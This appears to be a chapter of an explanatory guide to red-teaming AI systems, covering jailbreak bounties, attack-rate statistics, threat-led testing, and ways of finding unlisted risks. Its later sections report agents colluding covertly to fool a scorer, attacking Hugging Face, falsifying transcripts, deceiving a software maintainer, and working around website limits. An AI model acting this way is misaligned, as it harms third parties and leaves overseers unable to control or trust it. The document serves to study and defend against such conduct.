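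In the first, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with one method. Nobody did. (The prototype also refused too many harmless questions to be practical.)

In February 2025, Anthropic ran a public demonstration for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. No one got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

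If the demonstration had closed after five days, Anthropic would have had a second clean result. The two exercises used different questions and participants, so comparing them can't show whether the filter had become weaker or the attackers better. But the difference in results shows that a clean result with one group is weak evidence that the next group will also fail.

The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although it would normally investigate suspicious users and update its defences. But real attackers have longer than a week, and they may need the answer to only one question.

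Anthropic has since tested several successors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got substantially detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the older type of filter and two in 226,000 queries to a new design, about half the rate. With so few cases, this is weak evidence that the new design is less vulnerable. If the two filters were equally vulnerable, chance alone would give the new one two or fewer of the 15 about a quarter of the time. Universal attacks also took longer on the new design, where participants needed 100 hours for the only one, compared with an average of 27 hours for each of four on the older filter.

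Red-teamers in the bounty found no attack that made a cheaper third version answer all eight questions as fully as an unprotected model would. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues add that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. A client who saw only the bounty result would have thought that version stronger than it was. When a developer reports that an exercise found no successful attack, it helps to ask whether anyone outside the exercise found one. Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for the final version in more than 1,700 hours of testing.

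### What it costs to break four models

A bounty tests one developer's defences, but in July 2026 FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four leading models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) started with 67 known techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which attackers could combine in more than 100 million ways. Software chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

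Each combination was tested on harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattack. Testing began with eight requests in each domain. A combination that succeeded on at least half of them was tested on 24 more, and if it succeeded on half of those, it was tested on the domain's full set of 72. Timm and colleagues called a combination universal if it then succeeded on at least 75% of the set.

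| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The costs apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for ranking the models than for predicting how much a criminal would spend. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), warns that a model with no universal jailbreak in the test "is not certified secure".

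A gap of 63 to zero under identical conditions is strong evidence that some safeguards are much better than others. The zeros are harder to interpret, partly because Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which is an advantage a patient attacker has. By the auditing rule for clean samples, no successes in 1,000 random draws are also compatible with a success rate of about 0.3%. If the draws were typical of all 100 million combinations, about 300,000 could still work. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that someone found a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that resisted every attack in the test.

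The automatic graders' errors add to the doubt. When people checked 600 responses, mostly from earlier versions of the models, the graders had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If the graders missed the same share everywhere, an attack that worked on every request would have scored about 76%, barely enough to count as universal. Hundreds of attacks reached 75%, so the graders probably miss fewer of the most blatant answers. But the checked sample contained no successful attacks on Claude or GPT models, so the graders' miss rate for those models is unknown.

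The red-teamer's combinations succeeded far more often than the random ones, but mainly against the same weak points. Across the two weaker models and five domains, the two sets' success rates had a correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise made the attacks more effective without revealing different vulnerabilities. That is true of this test, but the expert had little opportunity to find anything new because they had to choose from the same 67 techniques as the software.

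These results also go out of date quickly. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced changes that cut the number of biology questions diverted to a less capable model by about 85%. The new settings may be just as safe, but FAR.AI's results come from tests of the old ones. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that models' scores changed from one day to the next, probably because developers kept adjusting their safeguards.

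### Gray Swan's contests

The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people attack models without knowing which one they are talking to. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the results, along with tests that reuse the attacks. In a contest of 24 models from 16 to 27 November 2026, attack success rates ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. In a separate test of safeguards against chemical weapons, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of breaking those of GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance for Gemini 4 Neon.

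People in these contests can adapt in ways that FAR.AI's fixed combinations couldn't, and there are many more of them than a developer could hire. Their skill varies, so the average includes many attempts that had little chance of working. An earlier contest tested whether hidden instructions in outside material could hijack AI agents, and 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. Gray Swan's *Latest News* reports that attacks succeeded against all 13.

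### One attempt or a thousand

A break rate of 0.3% describes a single attempt, so it can make a system look safer than it is against repeated attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Chance of success per attempt | In 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
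| 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 11.4% | 70% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

The top and bottom rows use the extremes from Gray Swan's November contest. One model looks 38 times safer than the other after one attempt, but barely safer after a thousand. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn and some requests may never succeed, but the calculation shows how much the choice of *k* matters.

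Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this problem in published research. One study had concluded that its new attack was better than an established one because it succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, compared with 31%. But the study gave the new attack 392 attempts at each request and the established one a single attempt. A method that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent an older model the same harmful requests 50 times each, without any added technique, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of 17 specialised attacks in an earlier study had scored 88% against that model, though with a different judge.

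Errors by the judge can create a difference between models where none exists. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of all attacks succeed against each of two models. The judge is 80% accurate on both but reports success rates of 46% and 60%. This would happen if the judge identified 76% of the successful attacks on the first model and wrongly flagged 16% of its safe replies, while the figures for the second were 90% and 30%. The judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the bias.

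The requests may not be harmful either. One set included ten political requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering one of them would clearly break the rules, answering two clearly wouldn't, and the other seven were borderline.

Definitions explain some contradictory headlines about the same model. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, counts 91 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8, while Timm and colleagues found no universal ones. Hall's company, 0DIN, deals in jailbreak reports and included any that worked by its own standard, whereas FAR.AI counted only those that worked on three-quarters of the requests in a dangerous domain. Both counts can be right. The main results above measure four different things:

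| Exercise | What one success means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public demonstration | One method gets detailed answers to all eight questions | One success in a week |
| Timm and colleagues | One fixed combination works on at least 75% of 72 requests | 0 to 385 successes among 500 expert combinations |
| Gray Swan's November contest | One attempt breaks a model | 0.3% to 11.4% of attempts, depending on the model |
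| Oathout and colleagues' test of six models | One message gets an answer that is offensive and specific enough to act on | Less than 1% to 44% of 1,849 messages |

To compare two chatbots, a client should have the same testers attack both in the same week, with equal numbers of attempts, and have people check a sample of the judge's decisions for each. A client with only published figures can rank models tested in the same exercise but shouldn't subtract a rate in one report from a rate in another.

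### How regulators have banks attacked

All of these tests target models and their filters. Financial regulators have the most developed procedure for test attacks on a whole organisation, called threat-led penetration testing. The Bank of England launched its version, CBEST, in 2014. The European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks followed in 2018 with a common framework called TIBER-EU. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms selected by authorities to undergo such a test, normally at least every three years.

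The firm begins with its critical functions, such as making payments, and identifies the people and systems that each depends on. The authority reviews this scope. Starting from critical functions makes it harder for the firm to put forward a well-defended but unimportant website for testing, and it gives the testers a goal that matters, such as gaining the access needed to send a false payment.

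Next, a threat intelligence provider investigates who would want to attack the firm and how those groups operate. It also looks for information an attacker could find about the firm, including leaked passwords and staff details. The testers turn its report into scenarios. One might imitate a criminal gang that wants to steal money, and another a foreign state that wants to stop payments.

The attack takes place on the live systems. Only a small control team inside the firm knows about it, so the security staff respond as they would to a real intruder. EU rules require at least twelve weeks of active attack. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a little help, such as an ordinary user account, but the report has to record that help.

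Afterwards, the attackers and defenders go through the attack together step by step. They compare the attackers' log with the alarms that staff saw, and discuss what would have happened if the attackers had made other choices. This review can show whether an alarm failed or somebody dismissed it. The attackers cannot tell the difference from their side, and the two problems need different repairs.

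The firm then writes a remediation plan with causes, deadlines and people responsible, and the authority follows it up. Under DORA, the authority also issues an attestation that the firm carried out the test according to the rules. A bank whose defences failed badly can receive one, so treating it as a pass mark would repeat the mistake Target's customers made with its security certificate.

The Bank of England publishes anonymous summaries of CBEST findings. The recurring weaknesses are fairly ordinary: poor passwords, staff with more access than they need, systems with missing updates or unsafe settings, networks without enough internal barriers, and monitoring that misses intruders. The tested firms have large security budgets and regulators who inspect them. Most would have had written policies on all of these points, so the findings suggest that policies and even routine checks leave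 gaps that a determined attacker can use.

### Five months without an alarm

In 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published an unusually full account of an exercise from the previous year. Its red team had imitated a hostile state's hackers and attacked a large civilian federal agency without warning the agency's security staff. The team got in, took control of important systems and stayed for about five months without anyone noticing. After the team told its few contacts at the agency about the unpatched weakness it had used to enter, the agency took more than two weeks to install the available update.

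CISA found that the agency collected and analysed too few of its records, and that its security teams worked too separately and relied heavily on recognising traces of known attacks. An audit that only checked that the monitoring tools were running would have missed these problems. In the second part of the exercise, the red team worked directly with the defenders to improve detection, much as banks do in a replay.

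The case shows that an organisation can have the usual defences and still miss an intruder for months. It can't show how common such failures are, since it covers only one agency and CISA chose to publish it because it was instructive.

### What AI developers disclose

AI developers publish far more about attacks on their models than about attacks on their companies. OpenAI announced in 2025 that the security firm SpecterOps was running simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems, but the announcement contained no results. Anthropic disclosed a little more when it let METR report on its three-week test. There appears to be no AI equivalent of the CBEST summaries, so outsiders can't tell how quickly a typical developer would notice an intruder copying its model weights.

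Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed report would help thieves. The Bank of England avoids this problem by pooling results from many firms, but there are so few leading AI developers that readers could probably guess which one had weak monitoring. A developer could still publish the scope of a test, its length, the assumed attacker, whether the testers reached their goal and how long staff took to notice. These details would give a thief little help and would be far more informative than the statement that a test took place.

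### Unexpected routes and fixed limits

Attacking known controls can lead to new discoveries. CISA's red team found that it could get from the agency's network into a partner organisation's through the trusted connections between them. Someone examining either organisation alone might have missed that route. Anthropic's researchers kept attacking their first filters and found two broad types of weakness that came from checking requests and replies separately, so they redesigned the filters. In both cases the harm had already been identified, but the route to it was new, which changed the risk profile.

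The shop's testers could make a similar discovery. Suppose the chatbot refuses to tell them a customer's home address but agrees to send a copy of her order confirmation, which contains it, to a new email address. The filter checks only chat replies, so it works as its designers intended and the thief still gets the address. The testers would find this because their goal was to get the address. If the shop had asked them only to defeat the filter, they might have spent six days rewording questions in the chat window.

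The choice of goal also limits what testers can find. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* focuses on universal jailbreaks that get past its filters, so a participant who finds something narrow but dangerous has less reason to pursue it. Anthropic's cybersecurity filters aren't meant to stop ordinary fraud, so testers could get plenty of help with a scam and correctly report that the filters had worked. FAR.AI's 360 requests all belong to five domains it chose beforehand. Even a bank's covert attackers follow scenarios based on what is known about existing criminals and states, so their tests would miss a danger with no attacker, such as a payment system that fails by itself.

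A client can get a little more from the same test by paying the testers for an extra half-day to write up anything strange they noticed.

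## Searching for risks that are not on the list

Because testers in an open search don't know which risk they are looking for, they can write down what they expect a system to do and look for departures from that. At the shop, the complaints handler and her fellow tester might start their two days by predicting how the chatbot will treat a late parcel, a recently bereaved customer or a child using a parent's phone. Then they talk to the chatbot. When a reply surprises them, they save the conversation, try to reproduce it and ask who could be worse off because of it.

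The shop withholds its list of known risks until the second day, because testers who read it first may see only what fits it. The testers then compare their surprises with the list. Most will be further examples of a listed harm. Some may be new ways of causing one, which means the risk profile has changed, and occasionally one will fit nothing on the list.

### Experts with a loose brief

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI searches for new risks with outside experts. Staff first roughly forecast where a new model might cause trouble, based on its new abilities and on problems with earlier models, and recruit people who know those fields. They then decide which version to provide, such as an early one without safeguards to see what the model can do, or a nearly finished one to see what customers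 will encounter. The experts get instructions and a way to record what they find. Afterwards, OpenAI checks whether each example breaks an existing policy or calls for a new one.

In 2024, while OpenAI was testing the speech version of GPT-4o, this method revealed that the model occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. Impersonation was a known risk because criminals were already cloning voices with other software, but a chatbot doing it by accident was new. Tests of written replies could not have revealed the problem. OpenAI restricted the product to preset voices and added a check that detects any other voice.

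Choosing experts by forecasting where risks will appear can miss the risks nobody forecasts. If nobody at the company expects trouble with wills and inheritance, nobody will invite a probate lawyer, and a chemist is unlikely to notice that the model gives bad advice about inheritance. Ahmad and colleagues add that as models improve, fewer people know enough to judge whether an answer is dangerous. There are also too few experts to find rare behaviour. If a model does something alarming in one conversation in 10,000, an expert who holds 200 conversations has about a 2% chance of seeing it.

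### The public as testers

A crowd can hold many conversations and bring many kinds of experience. At the 2023 DEF CON exercise, about 2,200 people held more than 17,000 conversations with eight models. But the organisers set 21 challenges, each with a stated goal, so the crowd mostly collected examples of harms the organisers had already thought of.

The following year's exercise was more open. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Participants could earn money by showing that the model's documentation needed to change because it was wrong or incomplete about the model's purpose, capabilities or dangers. A panel that included the model's safety staff judged the reports.

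This rule is a clever way to handle undefined harm, because a participant doesn't have to say which category a failure belongs to, only that someone who relied on the documentation would be misled. But a vague document is hard to contradict. If a shop promised only "helpful answers", testers would have very little to disprove.

Other organisers have recruited people for their local knowledge. In late 2024, Singapore's media regulator brought together testers from nine Asian countries to check several models for cultural bias, partly in the testers' own languages. A reply that insults a particular region or caste may look harmless in translation. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes a Microsoft alliance with universities and regional experts that is also meant to identify emerging risks.

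Volunteers still differ from the people a system may hurt. Someone who spends a weekend at a hacker conference is unlikely to be lonely, deep in debt or confused by a returns form. To find out whether a chatbot treats such customers badly, the testers have to imitate them, and they can imitate only the difficulties they know about.

### AI agents that write their own scenarios

Software can run thousands of conversations overnight. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for this search. A researcher writes a seed instruction of a sentence or two in plain English, such as "see what the model does if it discovers fraud at work". An AI auditor turns the seed into a scene by inventing the company, its emails and its software. It then plays the other characters and talks to the model for many turns. If one approach finds nothing, it can go back and try another. A second AI model,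 the judge, reads the transcripts, scores them for qualities such as deception and picks out the ones a person should read. Anthropic used an automated auditor with the same main parts for its 2025 report on whether its models might sabotage its work.

In the first published run, Anthropic gave Petri 111 seeds and tested 14 models. Some models tried to report their fictional employers to outsiders, a behaviour researchers had seen before. When the researchers varied the scenes, some models also reported conduct that was clearly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. The models may have been reacting to what looked like wrongdoing without weighing the harm. A tester can follow up an odd result like this by writing a few new sentences for Petri, instead of spending days testing by hand.

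Even with many scenes, the search is limited because people write the seeds and choose which qualities the judge scores. If a model flattered every character and no score covered flattery, the judge might rank those conversations as the least interesting. A client can partly correct for this by asking the judge to describe anything unusual in its own words and having people read some low-scoring transcripts.

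Bloom, which Anthropic released two months after Petri, starts from a named behaviour and writes many scenes to measure how often it occurs. This helps show how common a known problem is, but it can't uncover a new one. Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research* describes a Petri-based test with a similarly specific target. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave four Claude models safety research to do and an opportunity to undermine it quietly. None did so unprompted, but that is little evidence of what the same models would do in other work.

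Inventing more scenes won't stop models from recognising a test. The second version of Petri, released in January 2026, checks whether scenes look realistic, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

### Comparing a model with the one before it

A tester can compare a new model with its predecessor without first defining harm. The tester sends both models the same inputs and reads the pairs of replies that differ most. Suppose the shop's supplier upgrades the language model, and the shop replays 2,000 of last month's conversations through both versions. The old version offers a refund in 40 of them and the new one in 130. The manager would want to know about the increase, even though nobody had listed offering too many refunds as a risk.

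Developers more often compare models on known behaviours. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of the report Anthropic published with its model Claude Mythos Preview, includes a test of destructive actions in a coding tool. When testers supplied the beginning of the model's work, Mythos Preview behaved destructively 18–25% of the time, compared with 40–48% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. But a model could improve on this test while developing a new problem that the test doesn't cover.

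A lower score can also be hard to interpret. After Claude Mythos 5 broke into a real system during an evaluation, Anthropic built a simulation of the scenario and tested two newer models in it. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, though still at "concerning rates". Before every harmful action, the model stated that its environment was simulated. This was true, so the result doesn't show what the model would do if it believed the target was real.

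Comparing two models doesn't reveal a flaw they share. If the old chatbot gave bad advice about allergies and the new one gives identical advice, those conversations are set aside unread. Replaying old conversations also can't show how customers would have answered the new replies, so it may miss harms that build up over a long exchange.

### Rereading old transcripts

Records of real use and past tests contain behaviour that nobody would have thought to test for, but they are far too long for people to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the company used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The company found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to someone else's system, and disclosed them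 on 30 July.

This search left out some transcripts that it should have included. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while assembling records for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

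This is good evidence about break-ins over the internet, but weaker evidence about anything else. The first stage would have filtered out a conversation in which Claude misled a colleague if it involved no web address. The second stage used a Claude model to judge other Claude models, and the judge may share their blind spots.

Searches like this work best once somebody has seen an example, but getting the first one is difficult. After its own incident in July, AISI scanned about 40,000 old evaluation transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic likewise says that once researchers have a case study of an agent altering records or hiding a code change, others can measure similar failures.

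Even an accurate monitor leaves people with many cases to review. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Anthropic's monitoring found Claude circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of replies. That could still mean nearly 100 cases per million replies, and someone has to decide which are merely odd.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious discovery of 2026 came from none of these methods. In July, OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model trained to be persistent and work with other agents. The company had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software. This was impossible for perhaps 30–40% of the programs.

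Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. The first two work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety. Tens of thousands of agents were supposed to work in isolation. Many of those given impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another in a service that supplied software to all of them. From 8 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way.

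The agents believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they got by cheating. They set up joint projects to fool it, in which coordinators assigned work to other agents. Some agents sacrificed their own tasks to gather information for the group. About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, mainly because they hoped to find clues there about how the scorer worked. Of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was outside their task and unethical.

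OpenAI had received several warnings. Agents began leaving one another notes in May, during training. Around 26 May, an internal team saw some of this activity and some forbidden use of the internet. A security alarm on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 4 July, agents used the shared service so heavily that it crashed, and the staff who investigated found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still hadn't understood the significance of the message board.

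Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. The programmer Simon Willison notes that the company did not yet know which language model the attacker had used. Three days later, an alarm went off at OpenAI over a different attack, by agents on OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI staff connected the two incidents on 20 July, when they found stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face about them.

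OpenAI therefore learned of the attack from the victim and a security alarm, while the evaluation was measuring something else. Cyberattack was already a category in the company's safety framework, but the incident showed a large change in its risk profile. OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of its kind and now advises organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction.

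OpenAI set the dates of the investigation and agreed on the seven questions that the investigators would answer. The questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read them. The model's summaries contained errors and often reflected the agents' own view of events, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

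Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious experiment, so the main account is probably accurate. Still, reading records can be an unreliable way to find unlisted risks, because the agents may have had both the ability and a reason to change them.

### A hacking test that reached real people

Later the same month, AISI was comparing a new simulated network with an older one when agents took the 19 out-of-scope actions described earlier. AISI's *Incident Report* traces these actions to 10 of 122 runs, which used seven models in total. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to its model Mythos 5, which AISI tested in 43 runs.

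In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real, publicly used software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. Another agent left instructions that later agents found and used, similar to the message board at OpenAI but on a smaller scale.

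The data transfers that alerted AISI went through a network that hides where traffic comes from. The alarm came from general security monitoring that was not designed to watch the agents. AISI writes that it exists to uncover precisely this kind of behaviour, but the evaluation measured hacking skill, and without the suspicious traffic the team might have recorded a score without noticing the behaviour.

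AISI found that agents behaved this way even in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. So the behavior doesn't seem to come only from the missing rule about internet use, or from an error that made the task seem impossible in some runs without going out of bounds.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the evaluation as a simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model has written that everything is simulated. This advice matters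 for open search, where evaluators may be tempted to dismiss an odd result because the model seemed to treat the situation as an exercise.

Hacking and deception were both known dangers, so this too was a changed risk profile. The change was that an agent deceived real people though nobody had told it to. AISI writes that such deception "until recently, had been largely theoretical".

### Ordinary errands on real websites

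Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required payment or a password-like token, and evaded limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

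The detailed cases arose during harmless work such as searching the web, analysing scientific data and filling in forms, according to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report (2026). Claude had usually worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was treated as spam and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

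Anthropic collected these cases from its own evaluations and daily use, and judged that they had done very little harm. They still change the risk profile, because a company that worried about agents only during hacking exercises now has reason to worry about them when they fill in forms.

In all three investigations, an agent couldn't complete its task in the permitted way and used another way that was open. Red-teamers can write this pattern down as a risk model and test it by giving agents impossible tasks in a sealed environment and seeing what they try. The pattern could have been foreseen, because in September 2024, almost two years before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI publicly described a model that faced a broken hacking exercise and obtained the answer through the software that ran the exercise. The harm in that case was minor.

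### New to the field, or only to the team?

People sometimes justify red-teaming by saying it finds "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody knew they had failed to consider. A weaker claim is that it finds dangers a developer's other tests weren't looking for. The two claims are easy to confuse because both kinds of discovery surprise the team in the same way.

If the shop's testers discovered that the chatbot invents refund promises, the manager might call it an unknown unknown, even though a similar failure was already public. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares. An hour of reading about other companies' chatbots could have put this risk on the shop's list without any testing. Testing would still be useful because it would show that this particular chatbot has the problem.

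The finds in this section can be sorted in the same way.

| Find | What the developer or tester was doing | What brought it to light | How new it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o imitates a user's voice | Testing speech before release | Exploration by red-teamers | Voice cloning was familiar, but a chatbot doing it by accident apparently wasn't |
| Agents attack Hugging Face | Measuring hacking skill | The victim's announcement and a security alarm | New to the field in scale and coordination; cheating on impossible tasks was familiar |
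| Mythos 5 deceives a software maintainer | Trying out a simulated network | A security alarm | Predicted by theorists, but new in practice |
| Claude breaks into four real systems | Measuring hacking skill | Searches of old transcripts | New to the people running the tests; the attacks used known abilities |
| Claude works around limits on websites | Everyday tasks and evaluations | Anthropic's review of its own use | A familiar habit in a new setting |

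None of these discoveries revealed a risk domain that nobody had named, partly because the domains are so broad. "Loss of control" could cover almost anything an AI agent does against its operator's wishes, so a tester could find something astonishing that still fits an existing domain. Whether a discovery fits an existing domain is therefore a poor test of how much it should change a developer's plans. The attack on Hugging Face fitted two domains and still led OpenAI to stop all work with the model.

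Specialists can be surprised by a risk they already had a name for. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three investigators called the attack a "major warning shot". She studies this kind of risk professionally, so her surprise is some evidence that the scale of the cooperation was new to the field as well as to OpenAI.

This evidence supports the weaker claim well, but not the strong one. Open-ended red-teaming found the imitated voices and many smaller problems, but people discovered the most serious behaviour of 2026 through alarms, a victim and rereading. These cases aren't a fair sample, because the public rarely hears about failures that a red team catches before release. Still, they show that a client shouldn't rely on the red team alone to find new risks. Security staff, complaints handlers and outsiders who report problems all see things that testers don't. At OpenAI,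 the alarm of 27 June had already reached people who could have asked why hundreds of separate agents were talking to one another.

### Harms that no single conversation contains

Every example so far included at least one moment that would alarm a reader, such as a stolen password or a false name. A harm can also build up over thousands of exchanges that each look fine. Suppose the chatbot is slightly more discouraging when older customers ask about refunds. It is always polite and accurate, but it mentions the paperwork a little sooner than it does with other customers. As a result, out of every hundred older customers with a problem, four claim a refund when five should have.

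A tester who read any of these conversations would find nothing to report. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 4% at the usual 5% significance level, the shop would have to compare about 6,700 conversations with older customers and as many with younger ones. It would also need a reason to compare customers by age rather than by postcode, accent or time of day. If it tried enough comparisons, some would show a difference by chance.

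In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of effects. First-order effects are a system's immediate outputs, such as a false or offensive reply. Second-order effects are the longer-term results of people using it, and third-order effects are broader changes in society. They argue that today's tests mostly capture first-order effects, because testing single replies leaves out how people interpret the answers and what they do next. This is a position paper and reports no experiment, but the argument is hard to dispute, since a tester who reads only a chatbot's replies can't observe a customer giving up on a refund.

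They give red-teaming a smaller role than its enthusiasts do. Testers use it to identify ways a system could fail in real life, and a field test then follows ordinary users to find out how often those failures happen. People who know the setting describe beforehand what matters there. At the shop, the complaints handler might say, "Older customers seem to be giving up," and a field test could check that hunch.

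Testers can often recognise a harm to one person even if nobody has defined it. People who heard a chatbot speaking in their own voice knew it was wrong before anyone had written a policy about it. Testers fail to recognise harm when the victim is a group, when the damage takes months or when people like what is hurting them. For example, testers as well as users may give excellent ratings to a chatbot that agrees with everything its users say, as OpenAI discovered with a model it released in 2025. Reasonable people will also disagree about whether some effects are harmful. If customers stop phoning a shop because they prefer its chatbot, one tester might report growing isolation and another might report a good product.

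The shop can prepare for harms it can't yet describe by keeping records that would let it check a hunch later, and by checking every few months whether any group of customers has started to fare worse. But to find out whether older customers are losing refunds, the shop has to know how old its customers are, and holding that information adds to one of the two risks already on its list, the loss of personal data.

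## Judging how much a search has missed

The shop's two explorers finish with 30 reports of odd behaviour, which the manager sorts into nine types. Four types came up repeatedly, and five came up only once. With so many types seen only once, another day of testing would probably turn up new ones. If every type had come up several times, the explorers would probably have been running out of problems they were able to notice.

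### Counting the one-offs

The manager can roughly estimate the chance that the next report will be of a new type of failure. Suppose a large developer holds a public contest and receives 1,000 reports of failures. Its staff sort them into 60 types, 18 of which appear in only one report. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of types that appear only once divided by the number of reports, which is 18/1,000, or 1.8%.

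To see why, pick one of the 1,000 reports at random and set it aside. Its type is missing from the other 999 only if it is one of the 18 one-offs, which has a chance of 18 in 1,000. The next report to arrive has almost the same chance of being a new type. At the shop, the same calculation gives 5/30, or about 17%. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts that the statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, after working with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park.

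The estimate can differ noticeably from the true value. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) repeats a guarantee that holds for any mix of types: with at least 95% probability, the error is no larger than 1/*N* + 2.42√(ln 80/*N*), where *N* is the number of reports. For 1,000 reports, this limit is 16 percentage points, so the guarantee excludes only values above about 18%. A common approximation is less cautious and gives a range from 0.6% to 3.0% if ten of the 60 types appeared exactly twice.

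At 1.8% per report, the chance of seeing at least one new type in the next 100 reports is about 84%. The 1.8% doesn't determine how many types are still missing, because it could consist of a few dozen rare failures or thousands of extremely rare ones. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) mentions Anne Chao's lower bound from ecology on the number of missing types, which is the square of the number seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice. Here that is 18²/20, so at least about 16 types are probably missing. None of these figures measures how harmful the missing types are.

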